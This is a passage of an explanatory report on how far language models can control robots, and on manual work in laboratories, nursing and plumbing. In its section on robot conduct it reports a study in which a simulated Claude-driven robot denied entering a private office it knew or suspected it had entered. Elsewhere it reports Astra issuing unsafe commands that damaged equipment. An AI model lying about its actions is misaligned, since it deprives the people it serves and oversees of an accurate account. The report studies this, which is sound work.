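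When the force on the plug rose sharply, Astra could infer that something was blocking it, pull back and try a different angle. This supports Brooks's point about touch, although, unexpectedly, Astra made best use of touch when it received the readings as text. Astra still failed half the time, and simulators are least reliable when objects touch.

### What a simulator forgives

Astra did much better in simulation when the researchers who ran the flower trial relaxed two limits. They let it study recorded demonstrations beforehand and write itself notes and code, and they allowed it ten times the usual number of movements. With both changes, its success rate on RoboDojo reached 81.9%. The demonstrations covered four of RoboDojo's five categories of task. For the fifth, the open-ended tasks, Astra had to rely on what it had learned from the other four.

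Demonstrations sometimes improved Astra's performance and sometimes worsened it. When Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one example of each task with the objects in different positions, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9%. A written account of the same example reduced it to 12.9%. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, showing only the first and last pictures of a demonstration also made Astra worse, but providing the full set of pictures, movements and written steps raised its success rate from 64% to 86%. Detailed demonstrations of nearly the same task seem to help, while sparse ones may lead the model to copy positions that no longer apply. A robot working on a sink in an unfamiliar bathroom is unlikely to have a detailed demonstration for that sink.

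The extra movements helped even more, roughly tripling the success rate on RoboDojo, because Astra often detected a failure and tried again. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a robot completes far more jobs if it can retry a failed step. But retries in a simulator require only computation, and the simulation pauses while the model runs. A standard RoboDojo attempt involves 8 to 76 seconds of movement. Astra's computation took 55 minutes on average, at least 40 times as long.

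A real robot can't keep trying in this way. One arm's gripper touched the table while folding thin cloth and set off a protective stop, which usually ended the trial. A robot hand's finger joints stalled and reached 62°C during repeated attempts to grasp an object, and another robot's torso overheated, ending both attempts at collecting flowers. Zhang and colleagues abandoned their planned tests on real arms because Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment, though no one was hurt.

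*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also describes tests in a simulated apartment where the clock kept running while the model thought. Astra opened the refrigerator to put milk away, then moved on to some fruit and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. It kept pushing a tap that it should have turned, until the sink overflowed. While frying an egg, it correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but it took about 90 seconds to do so, and by then the egg had charred. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often Astra succeeds at such tasks.

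### Slow thinking and fast control

Astra has to pause for seconds before each movement, so it is far too slow to catch a slipping glass. In one trial, it directly controlled a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second, but lasted only five seconds.

Engineers can partly solve this problem by having a fast controller carry out the slow model's commands. In trials on a humanoid robot, Astra set the direction and speed, and the manufacturer's walking software moved the robot. Astra completed all three attempts at turning, approaching a target and stopping, and two of three attempts to pick something up from a table and drop it elsewhere. However, it spent about 90% of each run deliberating, and a single attempt at the table task took more than an hour.

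A specialised model can also act as the fast controller. In tests on RoboDojo, π0.5 alone succeeded 6.9% of the time, and Astra alone 15.6% in this set-up. When Astra only set goals and left π0.5 to carry them out, the rate was 5.8%, so good plans did not make up for poor control. When Astra reviewed π0.5's proposed movements, and changed or rejected some before the robot made them, the rate rose to 25.8%. Giving Astra demonstrations as well raised the rate to 54.2% but required about seven times as much text and image processing.

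Blanco (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Robots*, puts the processing cost of a run in Robocurve's tests at $0.94 for Astra and $2.12 for Claude Fable 5.1. Toropov's attempts cost about $5 each. For Astra at least, cost seems a smaller problem than time. An average RoboDojo attempt with the extended limit took three hours, which is too slow to be useful for a task like hanging up a few mugs, whatever the price.

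### Two months later

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, improved on several weaknesses that testers had found in September and October. One measure is Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for real two-armed robots. The robotics company XDOF runs it on six workstations, with 30 attempts at each task, and people record failed grasps and collisions. GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 19.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. It was the first model to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt on this test. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt task.

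In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. They had five practice sessions for each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code they wrote. They then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. It also succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor had brought, even though precise fitting had been its main weakness.

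The models did much worse on household chores. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got a total of five dishes into the rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The piano and the abacus stay still and have a few fixed parts, and the robot only has to touch them in the right places. To load laundry, it has to grip something that changes shape as it moves.

Playground, which evaluates robot models for developers, combines many such benchmarks into one index in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). It found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. Over the next three months, the leading model's odds of outscoring a fixed older model on these tasks rose 21-fold. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to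 43% over the same three months.

The best language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on real robots, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Those figures include nine failed attempts for every success, and a single attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $11.50. Playground calculates that if the pace since September holds for another year, the best model will complete about nine in ten, at about 3 minutes and $12 per completed task. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. In both projections, the time and cost of a single attempt stay the same, so the savings come entirely from failing less often.

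Three months is a short period from which to infer a trend. The imaginary robot that flooded every tenth kitchen also succeeded nine times in ten, and a benchmark can't measure how much damage the remaining failures would do.

### Good conduct in text and in a kitchen

A machine that works near people has to be safe as well as capable, and good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence that it will be safe. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but when they had to control a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse.

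Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Its generally good conduct was little protection if it misread the scene. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had, which is harder to blame on poor perception. These results mean that a care home couldn't rely on a model's record as a chatbot when deciding whether to let it handle patients. The rates don't predict how often such failures would happen in a real home, because the researchers designed the situations to bring them out.

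### Whether reasoning carries over to manual work

Some researchers think general-purpose models may completely replace specialised robot models. If they are right, skill at reasoning carries over to physical work, and the gap between proofs and repairs is closing. Sceptics think reasoning helps robots plan and perceive, but leaves physical contact, speed and reliability about as hard as before. One of them, Zeyu Shen of Princeton University, told Williams that Astra won't "just take over everything" in robotics, because it is too slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes.

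The best evidence for the optimists is the jump from 0.9% for GPT-5.5 to 22.5% for Astra, with the same software moving the arms. The jump also undermines Physical Intelligence's conclusion, nine months earlier, that large-scale robot training was essential. Playground found that language models that write better code are usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across 21 models.

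The newest models control robots better than their coding ability would predict. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above the trend on Playground's index, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of outscoring a rival. The general intelligence scores that Playground checked don't explain the difference either. Playground believes that developers have begun to train their models specifically for robots, though it can't confirm this from public results. If it is right, the gap between reasoning and manual work may be closing quickly, with better reasoning contributing little to the latest gains. Forecasters then couldn't assume that the next model to excel at mathematics would also be better at manual work.

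The sceptical reading fits the results from September and October well. On RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31% of attempts at open-ended tasks, compared with about 4% for the best specialised model. On precision tasks it succeeded in 4%, compared with about 20% for the best specialised model. *VICTR* (2026), which presents a controller built on a specialised robot model, includes a small trial of Astra and reaches the same conclusion, that Astra plans well but models trained on robot data are still better at carrying out the movements.

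Since November, the claim about contact has looked weaker. A model that can tie a knot and fit a part from a conveyor has some skill at contact, even if it can't load a washing machine. The points about speed and reliability still stand. Faster chips or smaller models could shorten the pauses, and a fast controller can already take over walking. But no general-purpose model has yet been shown to do a varied set of household tasks on real robots nearly every time.

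These trials also suggest that a lack of recorded robot movements explains only part of robots' difficulty with manual tasks. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.5, though neither received such recordings for these tests. Robots had also lacked common sense and an understanding of space, which a model can evidently learn without practising on the tasks themselves. Astra remained weakest at inserting plugs and fitting pieces, where success depends on forces that text and pictures seldom record. Its results improved most when researchers gave it those forces as numbers.

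## Laboratory technique, nursing and plumbing examined task by task

Most jobs combine work that models already do well with movements that robots still do badly. A nurse writes notes and gives injections, and a plumber prepares quotes and tightens nuts. To estimate how much of a job a machine could take over, we therefore have to go through its tasks one at a time, because a robot's success rate with knots and puzzle pieces measures only manual skill.

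O*NET, a US government database, breaks about 900 occupations into about 19,000 tasks. The table sorts the tasks of four occupations by the kind of work that makes up most of each task. Nursing has two rows because registered nurses and nursing assistants share patient care in American hospitals.

| Occupation | Deciding | Recording | Handling | Dealing with people | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
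| Biological technicians | 3 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 17 |
| Registered nurses | 7 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 27 |
| Nursing assistants | 2 | 4 | 21 | 6 | 33 |
| Plumbers | 8 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 30 |

The deciding category includes planning and inspection, and the handling category includes operating equipment. Many tasks mix several kinds of work, so someone else might sort a few of them differently. The counts also don't show how much time each task takes. But handling accounts for about two thirds of nursing assistants' tasks and about a quarter of registered nurses', a difference too large to depend on borderline cases.

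### Advice for untrained hands

According to O*NET OnLine's *Biological Technicians*, technicians keep logs, enter data and write up results, all of which models can help with. They also prepare specimens, weigh compounds, calibrate instruments and feed animals. A model can't do these things itself, but it might tell an untrained person how to do some of them.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial because they were concerned that AI might help amateurs acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Each could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions in the summer of 2025, about a month of full-time work in total. Half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models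 of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The five tasks started with measuring small volumes of liquid and went on to include growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA. The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no method. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could make as many attempts as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

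The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. Both rates were far below expectations.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as the researchers assumed in advance | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core sequence, as experts and forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core sequence, actual | 5.2% | 6.6% |
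| Growing cells, actual | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI had no effect, because the trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The chance would have been 73% if AI had tripled the odds.

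The other outcomes mostly favoured the group with AI. Its members succeeded more often at four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. On average, they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A pooled analysis of all five tasks, which the researchers added afterwards, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI seems likely to have helped, but only modestly.

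The details suggest that the models' mistakes contributed to the shortfall, along with the novices' lack of manual skill. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a culture sterile and recognise healthy cells by eye, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the group without AI taught themselves to do it. Assembling DNA went much worse. It required a model to analyse sequences and recommend particular fragments and chemicals, and the models frequently got these wrong. These were failures of reasoning, which has improved a great deal since mid-2025.

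Manual skill was still an obstacle. Few participants passed the first task, measuring liquids to within 5%, so on the second day the researchers added a looser standard of 10% to let people move on. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey manual technique better than text. The participants with AI found it less useful in the eighth week than in the second.

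The trial included no trained technicians, so it can't show how far advice can close the gap between a novice and a technician. A month of practice may have taught the participants more about pipetting than any adviser could.

### Experiments chosen by a model

Another approach is to have machines do the handling. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026), a paper from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, describes a system in which OpenAI's GPT-5 chose experiments and an automated laboratory ran them. The aim was to make proteins more cheaply in a mixture that contains the working parts of cells but no living cells. Researchers have studied such mixtures for years, but there are too many possible recipes to try them all.

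The model proposed a batch of recipes and sent them to a row of automated carts. The carts dispensed the liquids, kept them at the right temperature and measured the result, according to the trade publication R&D World. The test protein glows green, so an instrument could estimate the yield from the light. The model then analysed the measurements, formed a hypothesis about why some recipes worked better, and designed the next batch. In six months the system ran 36,000 reactions, or about 200 a day. It reduced the cost of the protein to $422 a gram, compared with the $698 another research team reported, and the yield per litre was 27% higher.

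The automated laboratory made biology somewhat more like proving theorems in Lean. Each attempt was small, and a machine could measure the outcome. A failed recipe wasted little more than the ingredients, and the next attempt started in a clean compartment.

People still came up with the scientific direction and objective, after discussing several possible problems with OpenAI, Ginkgo's Reshma Shetty told R&D World. They also set the constraints within which the model could design experiments. The carts moved and measured liquids, but a technician's job also includes maintaining instruments, collecting samples outdoors and examining animals for disease.

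The result comes from the companies that built the system and concerns a single test protein, so it may not extend to other laboratory work. Still, these machines needed much less dexterity than Hong and colleagues' participants, because engineers had arranged the work for them.

### Paperwork, corridors and beds

The task list for registered nurses on O*NET OnLine is mostly about assessing patients, keeping records, and instructing or supervising people. It doesn't include lifting or turning a patient. Only 33% of the nurses surveyed use their hands almost continually, though 57% rate the consequences of an error as extremely serious.

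For *A 36-Hospital Time and Motion Study* (2008), Ann Hendrich, Marilyn Chow and colleagues tracked how 767 nurses on general wards spent their time. Documentation took an average of 147.5 minutes of a shift, or 35% of the time spent on nursing practice. Coordinating care took 86 minutes, patient care activities 81 minutes and giving medicines 72 minutes. Assessing patients and reading vital signs took only 31 minutes. Hospitals have changed their record systems since then, but the figures show why software companies took an interest in nursing.

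AI documentation software records a conversation between a clinician and a patient, converts the speech to text and has a language model write it up as a medical note. The clinician then corrects the note and signs it. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 2025, one product reduced the time spent writing notes by about a tenth, and another made no clear difference. Nurses may benefit less than doctors, because they document many things nobody says aloud, such as how much a patient drank or the colour of a wound.

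If better software halved the documentation time in the 2008 study, each nurse would gain about 74 minutes a shift, or 18% of nursing practice time. A hospital could in theory then employ fewer nurses, but staffing rules might prevent this. California, for example, requires at least one nurse for every five patients on a general ward, regardless of how much paperwork there is. If staffing stayed the same, nurses would have more time for patients, and AI would have taken over a good deal of nursing work without replacing any nurses.

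Robots have made the most progress in hospital corridors. Self-driving carts, such as Aethon's TUG, have carried meals and linen since the 2000s. Diligent Robotics' Moxi, a newer wheeled robot with one arm, delivers medicines, supplies and laboratory samples. Nurses in the 2008 study walked between one and five miles in a ten-hour shift, so fetching things is a burden. The task also suits robots because corridors are flat, the containers are rigid, and a robot that gets stuck usually causes a late delivery rather than anything worse.

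Nursing assistants do most of the bedside work. Their task list on O*NET OnLine begins with turning or repositioning bedridden patients, and also includes feeding, washing and dressing them. Three quarters of assistants work so close to other people that they are nearly touching.

To turn a patient, an assistant explains what is about to happen and asks whether the patient is ready. The assistant moves any tubes out of the way, bends the patient's far knee, places one hand behind the shoulder and the other behind the hip, and rolls the patient smoothly onto one side. A pillow behind the back holds the position. The assistant then checks the skin for red patches, makes sure no arm is trapped and asks whether the patient is comfortable.

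Moving a patient takes considerable force. In 2007 Thomas Waters, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, recommended that caregivers lift no more than about 16 kilograms of a patient's weight by hand, which is roughly the weight of one leg of a 100-kilogram patient. But an elderly person's skin may tear if a hand drags across it, so the caregiver has to spread the force and feel whether the skin is sliding or moving with the body. An industrial robot is strong enough for this, and a robot with good touch sensors might be gentle enough, but it is much harder to build one that is both while the patient bends, breathes and shifts their weight.

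The task also depends on the patient's consent, which can change partway through. A patient with dementia may agree to be turned and then stiffen in fear. An assistant feels the resistance, stops and talks to the patient. A machine would have to distinguish fear from pain and from a stiff joint, because each needs a different response. If it made the kind of misreading that Bhamidipaty and colleagues saw in simulated robots, it could break the patient's hip.

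The Japanese research institute RIKEN built several robots to lift patients, including Robear in 2015, which had padded arms and a bear's face but never went on sale. A simpler Japanese machine called Hug helps people move from a bed to a wheelchair. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes a care home he observed, where the staff stopped using Hug after a few days because it was cumbersome to wheel between rooms and took up time they would otherwise have spent with residents. It could lift only a few of the residents comfortably. Hug could do the task, but it was no improvement on the staff, so its problem was as much economic as technical.

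Nursing assistants still need help with lifting, however. WTCS's *Foundational Concepts*, a nursing textbook from Wisconsin's technical colleges, notes that they have one of the highest rates of injury and illness of any occupation, partly from lifting and moving patients. A lifting robot therefore wouldn't have to be perfect to be worth having, since assistants are regularly hurt doing this work now.

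### One leaking valve

Plumbing is the most manual of these occupations. In O*NET OnLine's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*, 86% of those surveyed say they use their hands almost continually, and 64% work in cramped spaces at least once a week. Most of the 30 listed tasks involve installing pipes rather than repairing them. Replacing washers, mending pipes and clearing drains rate 66 out of 100 for importance, below planning a pipe system (77) and testing for leaks with a gauge (76).

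According to the careers publisher Vault, most plumbers follow set procedures. They inspect the site, cut, thread, bend and join the pipes, and fill the system with water or air to test it. But in a repair, such as replacing a leaking valve under a kitchen sink, each step depends on what the plumber found in the one before, so the work is harder to automate than the list of steps suggests.

A plumbing job starts with a call or message, and AI can already help at this stage. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, lists answering the enquiry, suggesting possible causes, preparing a quote and booking the appointment. A model that can interpret a photograph taken by the customer may also recognise the type of valve, which could save the plumber a second trip for parts. It can also tell the customer how to turn off the water in the meantime.

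A plumber often can't find a leak from a photograph alone, because water runs along a pipe before it drips. A wet valve may be sound and the fault may lie in the tap above. The plumber dries everything, waits, and runs a finger round each joint to feel where the moisture comes back. A novice who checks the joints in the order a model recommends may well find the leak.

Next the plumber has to reach the valve, which may mean emptying the cupboard, removing the waste pipe and lying on one's back with a torch. The plumber then shuts off the supply, but an old stopcock may not close completely, which changes the job. To remove the valve, the plumber holds it still with one wrench and turns the nut with another. Using only one wrench could twist the pipe and crack a joint inside the wall, where nobody would see it.

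If the nut won't move, the plumber cuts the pipe. The usual cutter has to rotate all the way round the pipe, so the plumber needs a smaller one or a saw where the pipe runs close to a wall. The cut has to leave enough sound pipe for the new fitting. Soldering works only if the metal is clean and dry, and it requires a flame near a wooden cupboard. A compression fitting, which seals by squeezing a metal ring onto the pipe, doesn't need a flame, but it will leak if the plumber tightens it too little or so much that the ring deforms. Finally, the plumber restores the pressure and watches for drips.

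Robots may soon manage each movement in this repair in a laboratory, but the variety is a greater problem. Suppose there were five pipe materials, four types of joint, three degrees of corrosion and ten cupboard layouts. A robot that had to practise every combination would need 600 sets of demonstrations (5 × 4 × 3 × 10). A robot that could learn each feature separately and combine what it had learned would need only 22 (5 + 4 + 3 + 10). Plumbers evidently do something like this, since no apprenticeship would be long enough to cover every combination. How well a robot can combine what it has learned matters more than how many hours of recordings it has.

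Robots struggle with long jobs even when each movement is simple. Nordqvist cites two simulated tests from before the recent improvement in general-purpose models. The leading system succeeded 89.4% of the time on short, well-defined handling tasks, but the winners of a 2025 contest with long household tasks completed only 12.4%.

Nordqvist's article is commentary, and no trial like Hong and colleagues' seems to have tested whether AI advice helps plumbers finish repairs faster or make fewer mistakes. The limits of robots are better documented. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) concludes that current robots can do little of the work in nursing or general repair, even in highly controlled environments.

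Work on new buildings is more promising. Hilti's Jaibot, launched in 2020, is a wheeled robot that uses a building's digital plan to mark or drill holes in ceilings, so that workers can hang pipes and cables. The plumbers' task list also includes anchoring supports in ceilings, which is tiring overhead work. The robot can drill these holes because the ceiling is bare, the holes are much alike and the plan is recent, whereas an old kitchen that several owners have altered has no such plan.

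A machine that can do only one task in a trade may also be of little use to an employer. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the Anthropic study, gives the example of welding. A robot with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished work. Automating all of this would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

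### Changing the workplace

These jobs are hard to automate for different reasons. Novices failed at assembling DNA partly because they had bad advice, whereas a machine turning a patient would have to be strong, gentle and almost free of serious errors. Kitchen plumbing is difficult largely because of what previous owners and builders did. More dexterous robots would help with some of these problems, but employers can sometimes remove the obstacle by changing the workplace, as railway companies did by laying track.

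A laboratory plate is a plastic tray with rows of small wells, and manufacturers around the world make it to the same outer dimensions. In the common 96-well version, the centres of neighbouring wells are nine millimetres apart. A machine can therefore calculate the position of every well from the position of the plate, and fill eight or more at once without having to detect each one. A technician handling a mixture of flasks and tubes has to look for each opening and adjust to its shape, a skill that is no longer necessary once the liquids are in plates.

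The redesign can also change the result. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* notes that experiments in plates often differ from those done by hand at a bench. Less oxygen may reach the mixture, and the shape of the container affects how the liquids mix. The best recipe in a plate may not be the best in a larger vessel, so somebody has to test it there.

Restaurants are doing something similar without robots. According to Nordqvist, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of food preparation workers to fall by 3% between 2025 and 2035, as businesses buy more ingredients that suppliers have already washed, cut or seasoned, and employment of cooks to rise by 7%. A factory can chop onions on a production line designed for the purpose, so no machine has to chop them in a cramped restaurant kitchen.

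Builders can do the same with pipes. In a factory, workers or machines can cut and join pipework at waist height, in good light, and test it before delivery. Some hotels and hospitals order complete bathrooms with the plumbing already inside, which a crane lowers into the building. Plumbers then need only make the final connections on site. Push-fit fittings, which grip a pipe when someone presses it in, make this easier because they require no flame and little skill with a wrench.

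Redesign helps least in existing buildings. If builders add one home a year for every hundred standing today, after 20 years only about one home in six will be new (20 ÷ 120). The rest will still have the pipes they have now, with two more decades of repairs. Replacing an old soldered joint with a push-fit one makes the next repair easier, but a robot making the replacement would still have to remove the old joint. Plumbers' installation work could therefore become much more automated while their repair work remained largely manual.

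Nursing falls somewhere between these cases. Hospitals already use ceiling hoists, low-friction sheets for sliding patients, and mattresses whose air cells inflate and deflate in turn to relieve pressure on the skin. Turning patients also relieves this pressure, so the mattresses let nurses do it less often, though nurses still have to turn patients sometimes and inspect their skin. A forecaster who asked only when a robot could roll a frail person over might overlook this kind of equipment.

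This qualifies Anthropic's finding about controlled environments. Tidying a room so that a robot can do the existing task may achieve little if the robot lacks the skill. Plates and prefabricated bathrooms work because they replace the task with a simpler one. O*NET's lists describe jobs as people do them now, so a forecast that rates each listed task can miss this route to automation.

### Less training and different pay

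AI advice might also change which people do the manual work. Plumbers already work with less-trained helpers. A task list titled *Helpers--Pipelayers, Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* includes drilling holes for pipes, cutting and threading new pipes, and helping to fit valves. If helpers could get a diagnosis and warnings about common mistakes from a model, they might be able to do some repairs alone.

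Whether a firm would gain from this depends heavily on how often helpers make mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a plumber costs $50 an hour and finishes a repair in two hours, for $100. A helper with free AI advice costs $30 an hour and takes three hours, for $90. If a botched repair causes $1,000 of water damage, the $10 saving disappears once the helper botches one more repair in a hundred than the plumber. The advice would therefore have to make helpers nearly as reliable as plumbers, not just able to do the job. Hong and colleagues' results aren't encouraging here, but their participants were complete beginners, and a helper already knows how to use a wrench.

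Firms could instead let one plumber supervise several helpers by video, with a model checking the video for errors and alerting the plumber when necessary. Licensing rules limit this arrangement, since many US states reserve plumbing work for licensed plumbers or people working under them. Registered nursing also requires a licence.

The effect on pay depends on which part of the job AI takes over. David Autor and Neil Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost the less skilled tasks, so their remaining work was more specialised, and their wages rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost more of their skilled work, which opened the job to more people, and wages fell while employment rose.

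By this reasoning, a plumber who no longer had to write quotes and keep records would spend more of the day on skilled work, and pay might rise. If AI also took over diagnosis, more people could do the remaining work, and plumbers' pay might fall towards that of helpers. It would fall less if manual skill is scarce, as the examples of the two wrenches and the deformed ring suggest it may be. Biological technicians, whose median pay was $25 an hour in 2024, usually need a four-year degree. If much of what they learn there is how to choose and interpret tests, good advice from AI could lower their pay more than it would lower plumbers' pay.

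Nursing assistants have little to lose in this way, because their training is already short and their pay never depended much on giving advice. Their median pay was $20.32 an hour in 2025, although they do some of the tasks that are hardest for machines. Pay depends on how many people can and will do a job, and most adults could learn to turn a patient. If robots remain unable to do it, assistants will keep their work, but their pay will not rise much unless too few people want the job.

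## Ratings of occupations by exposure to language models and to robots

Economists use exposure indices to estimate how much of the work in a whole economy a technology could affect. An index scores each of several hundred occupations by the share of its tasks that the technology could do or speed up. Exposure isn't a forecast of job loss, since a worker who gets through half the tasks faster may spend longer on the rest.

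### From task scores to a score for each job

To build an exposure index, researchers usually score every task in O*NET, average the scores within each occupation, and weight the occupations by employment to get a national figure. In a study of AI's effects on the labour market, Anthropic gives teachers as an example. AI can grade homework but can't manage a classroom, so teachers are less exposed than people who could do their whole job remotely.

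How task scores are averaged can substantially change an occupation's rating. In a hypothetical repair trade with three tasks, AI is very useful for writing quotes (a score of 1), somewhat useful for diagnosing faults (0.5) and useless for fitting parts (0). A plain average gives the trade a score of 0.5. But if quotes take 10% of the working day, diagnosis 20% and fitting 70%, the average weighted by time is 0.2.

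O*NET doesn't record how many hours each task takes, so researchers have to estimate the hours or find a substitute. One substitute is to double the weight of tasks that O*NET marks as core to the occupation. If diagnosis and fitting are core tasks and writing quotes isn't, the trade scores 0.4. The choice of weights could therefore move the trade a long way up or down a ranking, even if judgments about what AI can do stay the same.

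### Rules, patents and time saved

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided tasks into cognitive and manual, and each into routine and non-routine. A task is routine if a programmer can write it out as explicit rules. They expected computers to replace people at routine tasks of both kinds, such as record-keeping and repetitive assembly, and to help people with non-routine cognitive work, such as medical diagnosis. They thought computers would do little for non-routine manual work, such as cleaning and truck driving.

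In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019), Michael Webb rated the exposure of occupations to robots, software and AI by comparing job descriptions with patents. A program extracted pairs of verbs and nouns, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from both. An occupation scored highly for a technology if the pairs in its tasks were common in that technology's patents. Webb found that AI patents, filed several years before chatbots became popular, mostly concerned highly skilled work.

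Most later work follows *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues. They had both people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for each task without lowering the quality. They estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks done by about 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks done by 19%.

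These methods often disagree. Webb's AI index correlates at only 0.31 with one that Edward Felten and colleagues based on AI's progress on benchmarks, so either index accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, cite a comparison of seven leading indices in which the indices agreed least about the most exposed occupations, which matter most to a forecaster. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics sorted occupations into exposure categories in August 2026. Broad categories are easier to defend than exact ranks when a change of method can reorder the top of the list.

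### An index based on the paradox

All these indices measure what a particular technology can do, so they go out of date as it improves. Jacob Schaal tried to avoid this in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* by scoring tasks on how automatable they are in principle. Schaal took four factors from the literature on Moravec's paradox, mainly Erdil's essay, and had three language models score about 19,000 O*NET tasks on each. A score of 2 means a task should be easy to automate, and 0 means it should be hard. The instructions to the models included examples.

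| Factor | Example that scores 2 | Example that scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance variance | Devising trading strategies, because traders' results differ widely | Drawing blood, because trained staff perform much alike |
| Data abundance | Debugging software, because the web has countless examples | Adjusting machinery by feel and sound, because few records exist |
| Tacit knowledge | Entering data from forms, because a beginner can do it | Inspecting a venue for an event, because it takes long experience |
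| Algorithmic gap | Writing software documentation, because it is entirely digital | Repairing plumbing, because it requires touch and adaptation |

A task's overall score is the average of its four scores. Debugging software might score 2, 2, 1 and 2, for an average of 1.75. Mending a pipe might score 1, 0, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5. Schaal then averaged the overall scores of the tasks in each occupation, giving core tasks double weight.

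Management, the sciences, and the technology and engineering group had the highest exposure ratings, while maintenance, agriculture and construction had the lowest. Among occupations, online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers were near the top, and riggers, power-line installers and quarry workers who split rock were at the bottom. Exposure tended to rise with pay.

Highly paid work tends to need more tacit knowledge, so this factor makes professional jobs look harder to automate, while the other three make them look easier. Schaal gave all four factors equal weight but acknowledged that other weights were possible. If tacit knowledge counted for more, managers would look less exposed.

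### Whether the index tests the paradox

The ranking fits Moravec's paradox but isn't evidence for it, because the instructions already assumed it. The models had to apply Erdil's variance proxy, which treats a wide spread in performance as a sign that a task may be easier to automate, and to rate a task as hard if it needs a lot of physical manipulation. A model that followed these instructions would put construction near the bottom whether or not the paradox was true.

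One of Schaal's three kinds of validation was that the index agrees with Erdil's predictions, such as the early automation of software engineering. Since the index is based on Erdil's theory, this agreement shows only that the models applied the theory faithfully. Schaal recognised that the examples may also have influenced the models, because two of the examples of easily automated tasks involve software.

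Another was a correlation of 0.72 with the index of Eloundou and colleagues, so each index accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The instructions for the two indices were very different, so the agreement is some evidence that a language model's ratings don't depend on the exact wording. But both sets of instructions favour work that people do on a computer, so the indices could agree because they share a mistake.

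The last was agreement between the models that did the scoring. Scores from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had a correlation of 0.81, while Google's smaller model agreed less with either and produced usable scores for only about 60% of tasks. This shows that the ratings are fairly repeatable but not that they are right, since the models were trained on much of the same text, which probably includes a good deal about Moravec's paradox.

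The index does not correlate positively with most indices that predate language models, including Frey and Osborne's, although it does with Webb's index of AI patents. Schaal attributes this to a change in technology, which is plausible because welding robots and chatbots threaten different jobs. But that explanation doesn't establish which index will better predict the next 20 years.

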